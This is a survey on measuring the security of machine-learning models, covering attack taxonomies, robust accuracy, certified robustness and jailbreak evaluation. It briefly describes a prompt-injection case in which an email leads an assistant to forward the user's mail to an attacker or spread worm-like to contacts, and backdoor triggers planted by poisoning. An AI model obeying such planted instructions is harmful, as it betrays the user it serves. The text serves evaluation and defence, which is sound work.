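# Measuring the Security of Machine-Learning Models: Adversarial Robustness, Data Integrity and Confidentiality

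## Security goals for a machine-learning model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples it receives. The owner then runs the model on new inputs. An attacker can craft an input that produces a wrong or forbidden output, insert bad examples into the training data, or use an ordinary customer's access to copy the model or find out whose records it was trained on. Researchers call the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning. Measuring a model's security means quantifying its resistance to attack, which first requires defining what the attacker should be unable to do.

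Computer security traditionally has three goals. Confidentiality means keeping secrets from people with no right to them, integrity means guarding against unauthorised change, and availability means keeping a service usable for those who depend on it. In 2018 *SoK*, a survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, applied these goals to machine-learning models. Integrity of a model's outputs means that an outsider cannot choose them. Training data needs both integrity and confidentiality, because altered records change what the model learns and the records may be private, such as patients' files. The model's weights also need both, because anyone who can overwrite them controls the model and a rival might want to copy them.

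Availability fits less well as a security goal for a model. Papernot and colleagues judged it ill defined for a model in isolation. The system that runs a model can be out of service, but a file of weights cannot. They also warned that a secure model is necessary but not sufficient for a secure system.

### The main attacks and the NIST taxonomy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, such as a stop sign changed to pass for a speed-limit sign. A jailbreak is an input that a user uses to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, document or email, and a model follows them when it reads the text while working for a user. The user is often the victim. The attack is possible because language models take in data and instructions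 through the same channel.

Poisoning changes a model's behaviour by inserting or altering training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a signal chosen by the attacker. Backdoors usually result from poisoning. Two other attacks breach confidentiality. Model extraction copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it, and membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data.

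The standard taxonomy of these attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies each attack by the stage of the model's life at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. It uses "privacy" where traditional security taxonomies use "confidentiality". For generative models it adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. Jailbreaks need this category because the attacker is the user, who steals nothing and receives exactly the output requested.

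| Attack | Stage | Attacker's goal | Capability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Deployment | Integrity | Control of inputs, or query access |
| Jailbreak | Deployment | Misuse | Query access |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Availability, integrity or privacy | Control of something the model reads |
| Poisoning | Training | Mostly availability or integrity | Control of some training data |
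| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Mostly integrity | Control of some training data and of later inputs |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy of the model | Query access |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy of the training data | Query access |

Within each category in the table, attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the interface that ordinary customers use. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to learn what the worst adversary could do. Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, as white-box.

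An attacker with only black-box access to a model can still gain some of the advantages of white-box access. For example, an attacker can develop a jailbreak on a model whose weights are public and then try it on a closed one, often with success. Extraction starts from black-box access and can give the attacker close to white-box knowledge of the model, so it is often a first step towards another attack.

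NIST (2026) released a draft new edition of the map on November 9, for comment until December 18. The draft concentrates on attacks against agents, which are systems in which a model takes actions with software tools.

### From a goal to a measurement

A tester cannot check a goal like "the model keeps its integrity" until it is made more specific. Papernot and colleagues write that security can only be measured against the goals and capabilities of the adversaries a system is meant to withstand. A threat model is a statement of these goals and capabilities and of what the attacker knows. The tester also needs a success criterion for judging whether an attack worked, an attack budget that limits the size of the change and the number of attempts, queries or poisoned documents, and a way to combine the results of many attacks into one figure.

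All of this is visible in the textbook formula for adversarial examples. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, a guide for security practitioners, write the attacker's problem as

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

x is an image made of n values between 0 and 1, δ is the attacker's change to it, C is the classifier, and ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. The implicit threat model is that the attacker may alter only the image. The first condition defines success as a changed answer. Testing for a wrong answer instead gives a somewhat different number, since a change can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. A ceiling on ‖δ‖ₚ sets the attacker's budget, and a natural summary is the share of images whose answer no change within that budget can flip.

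In the same guide's description of poisoning, the attacker adds N samples to a clean training set of M samples, so the budget is N, or the fraction N/(M + N). The attacker tries to maximize the trained model's errors on chosen targets. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead wants the trigger to work with high probability while performance on clean data stays the same. An ordinary accuracy test therefore has almost no chance of detecting a good backdoor.

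Limiting an attacker to a small ‖δ‖ₚ makes sense for images, where it approximates the changes a human eye would miss. It makes much less sense in other domains. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro give the example of malware, where the altered program may look quite different from the original as long as it still runs as malware and the classifier labels it harmless.

Consider an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. Here the size of a change hardly matters, because the attacker writes the whole message. Vassilev and colleagues describe two attacks on such an assistant. In one, an email carries instructions that make the model forward certain messages to the attacker's inbox. In the other, the email makes the model send similar malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list, and so spreads like a worm. Suppose that the company behind the assistant trained it on 100,000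 old emails and wants it to "be secure". With invented figures, that wish might become:

1. Inputs: a stranger who can only send the user email, and who may rewrite each attack up to 20 times after seeing how the assistant reacted, gets it to send a message the user did not ask for on at most 5 of 500 attack goals.
2. Data: a person who wrote 100 of the 100,000 training emails, and who chose a trigger phrase, gets the assistant to send mail to an outside address in at most 10 of 1,000 test emails containing that phrase.
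3. Secrets: the company writes 2,000 fictitious emails and adds a random 1,000 of them to the training data. Someone with 10,000 queries tries to name those 1,000 and, while wrongly naming no more than 10 of the emails left out, correctly names at most 20 of those included. Blind guessing at the same rate would find about 10.

A tester can check each of these statements, and each can turn out false. They are also narrow. The first, for example, does not cover a twenty-first rewrite, a colleague with access to the company's network, or an attacker who has read the assistant's hidden instructions. It also depends on a judge, the person or program that decides whether the user "asked for" a message, and judges make mistakes. None of the statements establishes whether 5 in 500 is good enough, and NIST's taxonomy deliberately takes no position on that question.

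### Security, reliability and the worst case

*AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides by the NIST report's lead author, separates inherent risks, such as errors, hallucinations and implementation flaws, from adversarial risks, which come from deliberate actions by motivated people. Software that sends an email to the wrong person without an attacker's involvement has a reliability problem, while security deals with the adversarial risks.

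The same flaw can matter much more under attack than in ordinary use. Suppose an email assistant confuses two contacts called Anna once in every 10,000 emails. A user who sends 20 emails a day will meet the error about once in 500 days and may reasonably tolerate it. But if a particular wording causes the confusion, an attacker who discovers that wording can produce the error at will. Ordinary testing measures the average case, or how often the model fails on the inputs it normally receives, while security concerns the worst case because the attacker chooses the input.

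Averages can mislead even within a security test. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attack emails succeed, a rate of 2%. If all 20 rely on one trick, the 2% reflects the tester's collection of emails, not the danger to users, because anyone who learns the trick will use only that. Vassilev and colleagues treat accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. They report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do badly on robustness, and that optimising for robustness may reduce accuracy. Good average performance is therefore not evidence of good worst-case performance.

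An operator may not be able to tell from the outside whether a model is failing because of an attack or for some other reason. In its 2022 guidance, *Principles for the security of machine learning*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks designers to work out what would happen if a model's error rate spiked because of an attack, unfamiliar inputs or gradual drift in the data. Security and reliability still have to be measured differently. Sampling more normal traffic improves an estimate of reliability but does very little for an estimate of security, which requires someone to try to break the system.

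### What attacks and proofs establish

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists and disproves the claim that no such attack works. People may still argue about whether the threat model was realistic.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Suppose a tester sends 300 independent attack emails and none succeeds. If each had a 1% chance of success, the probability of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But that rate applies only to the kind of emails the tester wrote, and a real attacker may write other kinds. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find, and that a result holds only for the moment of testing. New attacks or more capable models can overturn it.

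Only a proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. For example, differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much one record can change what a training process produces, which implies an upper bound on how well anyone can do at membership inference. Auditors establish a lower bound on the true leakage by attacking the trained model and measuring how well the attacks succeed. The gap between the two bounds can be wide, because the theoretical analysis is often loose. Differential privacy protects the training records but offers no guarantee against extraction of the model itself.

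According to Vassilev and colleagues, widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, meaning proofs that hold whatever computing power the attacker has, and most defences remain in use because they appear to work. They contrast this with modern cryptography, but the contrast slightly overstates how much cryptography has been proved, since much of it relies on the unproved difficulty of problems such as factoring.

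Other results, however, point to limits on how secure a model can be. One result is that as long as a model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to attack. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating systems. The NCSC had already told developers, on practical grounds, that they could never assure complete security.

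Testing is still useful. Vassilev and colleagues argue that it can close off many lines of attack and make a successful attack take more effort than would-be attackers will put in. On that view, the most informative part of a failed attack is how much effort the tester put into it. Three hundred failed attacks on the email assistant cannot establish that it is safe, but they give some indication of how much effort it would take to break it with the methods the tester tried.

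### Why results are hard to compare

Vassilev and colleagues consider published results in this field "routinely incomparable". The first reason they give is a lack of reliable benchmarks for defences against evasion (attacks by adversarial examples) and poisoning, which leaves papers relying on different assumptions and methods. For example, two companies might each report that 1% of attacks on their email assistants succeed. If one allowed a single attempt per goal and the other allowed 20, the second company's result is much stronger, even though the reported rates are the same. Public test sets exist for some attacks, such as HarmBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for prompt injection against agents, but they help with comparison only when testers also use the same threat model and attack budget.

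A second difficulty is that a defence has to withstand attacks its inventors did not foresee. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break their own defences, but observe that this takes so much time and skill that many evaluations fall short. Defences often look very strong when published and fail soon afterwards against a new type of attack. A high score alone therefore does not show whether the defence is good or the attack was weak.

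Even careful tests may not show which defence is best, because a defence can improve one property of a model while worsening another. Suppose that one defence leaves a classifier with 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 40% under attack, while another leaves it with 85% and 55%. Neither is better on both measures. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such properties together and plotting them against each other, which shows when one defence is better than another on one measure and at least as good on the other. The choice between the two defences in this example would still depend on how often the owner expects an attack and how serious a mistake would be.

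## Tested and proven robustness to altered inputs

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker alters each of them within a stated limit. Researchers have developed the measure mainly on image classifiers, where the alteration and its limit are easy to specify. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large model. Attacks give an upper bound and mathematical proofs give a lower one, and the two can be far apart.

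### The ball around an image

Computers usually store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. An attack budget for images consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change δ, and a radius ε, the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The images within ε of the original form a ball around it.

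The usual test set is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as cats, horses and trucks. Testers mostly use the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, so the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 levels in either direction. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual radius is 4/255. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few places. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one value by 255 levels, 100 values by 25 or 1,000 values by 8.

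For a classifier f and N test images x with correct labels y,

robust accuracy = (1/N) × the number of images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This is a worst-case measure because it covers every point in the ball. If a single point produces a wrong answer, the image counts as a failure, however rare such points are. There can be too many points to check them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each of which can take up to 17 levels within the budget, so the ball can hold up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

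Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly without an attack and 450 correctly under attack. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate among correctly classified images is 50%, because the attack caused errors on 450 of the 900 images that the model had classified correctly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the attack success rate over all inputs, so the 100 images that the model got wrong without an attack also count as successes. By that definition, the success rate is 55%.

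Attack success rate can also make a worse model look better. A second classifier that gets 600 images right when clean and 450 under attack has the same robust accuracy as the first, 45%, but an attack success rate of only 25%, compared with 50%. It appears twice as hard to attack, even though it gives no more right answers under attack and far fewer on clean images.

### How an attack searches the ball

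During training, an algorithm computes how a model's error, or loss, responds to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. This list of responses is the gradient. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient with respect to the pixel values instead, and adjust the image to increase the loss. The simplest attack takes one step of full size:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

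Every value moves by ε in whichever direction hurts the model more. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ))],

where Π pulls any value that has left the ball back to the edge. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, a value of 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108. If the next step would take it to 110, Π returns it to 108.

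The same procedure is the basis of adversarial training, the most successful practical defence. The developer attacks the training images as training proceeds and teaches the model the correct labels for the altered versions. With a ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

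A gradient search is local, so it may stop at a minor peak of the loss, or get nowhere because the loss is almost flat around the image. The standard test, AutoAttack, therefore combines four attacks. Two are self-tuning versions of PGD, one of which tries to increase the loss while the other steers towards particular wrong classes. The third looks for the nearest point at which the model's answer changes. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes, keeping those that help the attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it.

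*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) illustrates the value of combining the four attacks, with results for a face-recognition model that had a defence meant to protect its training data. The model's accuracy was 95.0% on clean inputs and 88.8% under Square, so a test with Square alone would have made it look highly robust. Its accuracy was 16.9% under the nearest-point attack, 0.9% under each version of PGD, and 0% under all four attacks together. Square was still effective against the undefended version of the same model, cutting its accuracy to 0.2%.

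The AutoAttack suite can succeed on inputs where even a long PGD run fails. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four adversarially trained ImageNet models. One scores 46.5% against 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% against AutoAttack, while the strongest drops from 63.9% to 62.3%.

These differences all run in one direction, because a successful attack proves a weakness while a failed one does not rule it out. Every image wrongly scored is therefore scored in the model's favour, and tested robust accuracy can equal the true figure for those images or overstate it, but never understate it. (Ordinary sampling error comes on top. With 1,000 images and a score of 45%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.)

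### Weak attacks and incompatible scores

Testing a model with attacks can overestimate its robustness but not underestimate it, so the quality of the attack matters as much as the quality of the model. To measure attack quality, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attacks on nine neural networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and gave every attack the same amount of computation. Earlier comparisons had often allowed some attacks restarts or lengthy tuning while running others only once.

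They also found that researchers had judged attacks by incompatible success criteria. Some report the success rate at a fixed ε, others the median size of the smallest change that works. In an invented example with five images, attack A fools the model with changes of 2, 3, 4, 12 and 14 levels, and attack B with changes of 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7. A is better by median size, at 4 levels against 7, but B is better at a fixed budget of 8 levels, because it succeeds on all five images and A on only three.

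Cinà and colleagues replace both criteria with a score they call optimality. For each model, they plot robust accuracy against ε for every attack and take the lowest accuracy at each ε as the best known result. An attack's score depends on the area between its curve and the curve of these minimums, and is 100% when the two coincide. Only a few attacks consistently came close to the best known results, among them APGD, the self-tuning PGD that AutoAttack uses.

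Most worryingly, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 when run from one public library and 26% when run from another. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Because both versions have the same name, a company could install the weaker one and unknowingly report an inflated robust accuracy. Even a score of 100% does not mean that an attack finds the true worst case, because optimality only compares attacks with the best of the 102.

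### The best results on image benchmarks

The main public record of tested robustness is RobustBench, a leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted models. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary model classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly but 0.0% under attack. An adversarially trained model from 2018 scores 44.04% under attack, and the leader, by Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 73.71%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97%, using a different type of network and tens of millions of computer-generated training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, includes the leaderboard's figures for ImageNet.

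| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Result from | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench, top entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | RobustBench, top entry | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Bunzel, top entry | 78.80% | 62.12% |

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher ImageNet accuracy that is not on the leaderboard, 71.0% under AutoAttack for ℓ∞ changes. The model has a billion parameters and was trained on a billion images.

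AutoAttack can be too weak. RobustBench therefore treats it as complementary to attacks designed against a particular defence, and lists the lowest demonstrated accuracy as "best known". Adding a method called MeanSparse to the 73.71% model seemed to raise its score to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the method lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original score. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. MeanSparse also produced the 62.12% on ImageNet, so that figure may also be too high. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack scores throughout and does not account for the lower figures.

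Robustness rose from 44% to about 75% in seven years, but Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that the same methods can close the remaining gap. They trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90%. They estimated in 2024 that even reaching that level on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Better algorithms could change the estimate.

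### Certificates and the smoothing radius

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given radius can alter the model's answer to a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right and for which such a proof exists. No attack within the radius can succeed on these inputs, so certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, which in turn cannot exceed the accuracy measured under test attacks.

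Exact verification of large networks is too slow, and the most widely used alternative is randomized smoothing. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. Let A be that answer, with probability p_A, and let B be the runner-up, with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

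R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

To see why, note that moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The cloud may then cover less of the region in which f answers A. Nobody knows the shape of that region, only that it held a share p_A of the original cloud, so the proof assumes the most damaging shape. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics identifies it as a half-space whose flat boundary stands at right angles to δ. Only distance along δ then matters, and along that line the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After a move of length r the centre of the cloud is r closer to the boundary, and the probability of A is

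Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

By the same reasoning, the probability of B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). A stays ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ,

and solving for r gives the radius R.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the inverse normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Within that distance, an attacker could shift one colour value by 163 levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 each, without changing the answer. In the worst case, A's probability falls to 75% at a distance of 0.3 and to 50%, equal to B's, at 0.64.

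Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight. Someone who knows only p_A and p_B cannot certify a larger ball, because some classifier with the same probabilities fails just outside the certified one. Real networks are rarely this worst case, so g is usually robust beyond the certified ball.

In practice nobody knows p_A exactly, so the operator estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. The sample size also caps the radius. If all of 200 noisy copies are classified as A, the lower limit for p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/200), or 0.966, and with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 0.91 (taking p_B as 1 − p_A). With 100,000 copies the cap rises to about 1.9, but the operator has to run the network 100,000 times for one image. The certificate covers only g, so a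 company that certifies the smoothed model and then deploys f to save money has no guarantee.

Noise also hides detail that f needs. In the 2019 ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The largest radius required σ = 1.0, which cut clean accuracy to 44%, compared with 67% at σ = 0.25. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduces this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. An attack must not be able to change that choice, so the method smooths and certifies it too, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On ImageNet, the method beat earlier ones by 17.1% at radius 1.0, but it needs about 60% more computation per input.

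Robustness can also be certified without random sampling. If a network's output can change by at most K times the ℓ2 size of the input change, K is a bound on its Lipschitz constant. A two-class network that decides by the sign of its output f(x) then cannot change its answer within a radius of |f(x)|/K. Keeping K small is difficult because the simple bound multiplies the constants of the layers, so ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give K ≈ 58 and divide the radius by about 58. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks from operations that never stretch distances, which keeps K at 1. It scales the design to between one and two billion parameters, where earlier systems had mostly stayed below 32 million, and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at radius 1 over earlier models of this kind.

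### How far proof lags behind testing

The tested and proven accuracy of a single model can differ by less than half a point. RobustBench lists a small 2020 network, trained to be easy to verify, with a tested accuracy of 32.64% and a proven accuracy of 32.24% at the usual CIFAR-10 radius. Its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and the leading entry on the same test scores 73.71% under attack, with no proof. An owner who requires this kind of proof therefore gives up more than half of the robust accuracy that appears achievable in testing.

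*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a wider gap on a single model, of up to 30 points between tested robustness and certified accuracy. Much of this gap may not be real robustness. The attacks came from a substitute model and did not adapt to the defence. The tested figure is also the share of correctly classified inputs on which the attack failed, and this share is normally higher than robust accuracy. For the classifier in the earlier example, it would be 50% instead of 45%. The certificates use only 200 noisy copies per input, which lowers certified accuracy.

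*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest recent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method. There are two reasons not to read this as a breakthrough. First, the radii are measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the input, and an ℓ1 ball is much smaller than an ℓ2 ball of the same radius. Second, the method replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation. Unless the calculation also bounds the error of that approximation, the result is an estimate and not a proof about the network itself.

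Certificates and leaderboard scores are not directly comparable, even when both concern ImageNet. A typical input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of only 1/√150,528 each, or about two-thirds of one level, while the usual ℓ∞ test allows 4 levels. A certificate of radius 1.0 therefore guarantees robustness over only about a sixth of the ℓ∞ radius used in testing, so a certified 37% and a tested 62% on ImageNet measure robustness to different sets of changes.

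### From a small ball to a secure system

Suppose attacks within a ball of radius 8/255 fail on 74% of test images. Even if the test was as strong as possible, concluding that attackers will fail about 74% of the time requires assuming that they stay inside the ball, that no change inside it alters the right answer, and that the images in use resemble the test set.

Attackers do not have to stay inside the ball. Someone who controls the whole image can rotate it, paste something over it or send a different picture. The best argument for small-ball tests is that they still set an upper limit on robustness. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails inside the ball will do no better against a less restricted attacker. (The exception is an attacker who lacks fine control, such as one who has to print a sticker and rely on a camera to photograph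 it.) Robustness also extends somewhat beyond the ball used in training. The billion-parameter model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, yet it beat the previous best models trained this way by about 14 points against ℓ2 attacks and 13 against ℓ1 attacks.

Robustness to altered inputs may not extend to other images. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet models confidently labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. The search needed only the models' output probabilities. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgments per picture. Each model's labels matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

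The chance-level result is less bad than it sounds, because the two models disagree on every picture by design. Whenever one matches a person's judgment, the other does not, so their average agreement has to be 50%. The result does show that none of the four models is much closer to human judgment than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Someone free to construct images from scratch can therefore find many that people classify fairly consistently and robust models get wrong.

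The assumption that small changes don't alter the correct answer is also false in some cases. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team and GPT-4 the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. They judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four could still recognise the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human judges chose the same wrong class as the model, so the attack had in effect changed the correct answer.

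A model that still answered "horse" for a picture that now looks like a deer would be counted as robust but would be wrong. If people would correctly label all the images that the model got right, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to where the fitted curves flatten out. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact share of invalid images is uncertain because the panel was only three colleagues and a chatbot, but 100% is clearly the wrong target at this radius. Certificates have the same defect, since they guarantee a constant answer even where the right answer changes. A smaller radius or a screened test set would reduce the problem, though a smaller radius also covers fewer attacks.

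In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes, which kept the content the same, and attacked various models at each size. The larger the image, the less distortion the attacker needed, even when the model had extra protection. Tests on images of 32 by 32 pixels may therefore overstate how robust a model would be on camera images, which are far larger. Smoothing may partly offset this problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under more noise, so the operator can raise the noise level σ and certify a larger ℓ2 radius.

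A more basic problem is that robust accuracy takes the worst case within each ball but averages across images, and an attacker can often choose which image to use. If a model withstands attack on 74% of images, an attacker with ten random images has a 95% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.74¹⁰). The average is an appropriate measure when the attacker must use one particular image, such as a photograph of a given person.

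Certificates help here because an operator can compute one for each input as it arrives, whereas test scores require a test set. Suppose an incoming image has a certified radius of 0.64 and an attacker has altered it by less than that. The original image then lies inside the certified ball, so g would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since the model can misclassify the original too.

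### Rejecting suspicious inputs

In 2022 the computer scientist Florian Tramèr proved that detecting tampering in an image is almost as hard as classifying the altered image correctly. Many researchers have proposed detectors that would let a system refuse to answer when it finds tampering, because detection seems easier than correct classification.

Suppose a detector and classifier together are robust at distance ε, meaning they classify clean images correctly and either reject or correctly classify any altered version within ε. A new classifier can then be robust at distance ε/2 without rejecting any image. Given an image z, it searches everything within ε/2 of z for an image that the detector accepts, and returns the original classifier's label for that image. If z is within ε/2 of a clean image x, the search must succeed, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted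 image in range is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, so its label must also be correct.

The search would take far too long to run, so the construction does not produce a usable classifier, and detection may still be easier than classification in practice. The theorem is mainly useful for checking claims. A claim of near-perfect detection at 8/255 implies that a near-perfect classifier at 4/255 exists, learned from the same data. Tramèr found that most of the published detectors he reviewed implied classifiers far better than any known, which suggests that they had been tested against weak attacks. Later attacks adapted to the detector tend to confirm this.

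### The price in clean accuracy

Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than ordinary models do. According to Bunzel, papers on robustness rarely show how many more, because they compare a new robust model only with older robust ones. Across the 186 models, the average loss of clean accuracy compared with an ordinary model of the same or similar design ranges from 3.5 points, for small ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10, to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it is 8.5 points. Only two models did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points or less.

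Part of the loss may come from how the models were compared. For about half of them, Bunzel had no figure for an ordinary version of the same design and used the figure for a related design instead. The published figures also come from different training methods. With exact matches only, the range narrows to between 4 and 14 points. The loss has also shrunk over time on ImageNet, where the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. Some theorists consider a trade-off unavoidable, while others think better training can remove it. In the results so far, it appears to have shrunk but not disappeared.

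A rough calculation shows how common attacks must be before a robust model is the better choice. Suppose that a share p of inputs comes from attackers who stay inside the ball, that an ordinary model gets all of those wrong, and that every mistake does the same harm. In RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10, the ordinary model is right on 94.78% of clean inputs, and the best robust model is right on 93.68% of clean inputs and 73.71% of attacked ones. The robust model therefore makes fewer mistakes overall once p exceeds about 1.5%. But the best ordinary models reach 99.5% on clean CIFAR-10 inputs, which raises the break-even point to about 7%. Few owners of an image classifier would expect one input in fourteen to be an attack, so for most of them the case for a robust model depends on a successful attack doing much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

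## Attack success rates for language models

The attack success rate of a language model is usually the share of attack goals, such as obtaining a working plan for a phishing site, that an attacker achieves with a stated method. Testers use it as they use robust accuracy for image classifiers, but it depends on more of their choices. Changing one of those choices can multiply the rate even when the model stays the same. Researchers have studied these choices mostly for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

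### Why free text has no perturbation ball

In text, unlike in images, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Adding "not" can reverse what a sentence means, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. A user who wants forbidden instructions also has no original text to stay close to, and may present the request as a story, a cipher or a computer program.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that research on language models almost always leaves the attacker's input unbounded. It therefore lacks a common scale for comparing defences, which the norm ball provided for image models. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model. This makes sense for jailbreaking, because the attacker wants one harmful answer and does not care whether the rest of the model still works. It would be pointless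 against an image classifier, since anyone can retrain a classifier to be wrong.

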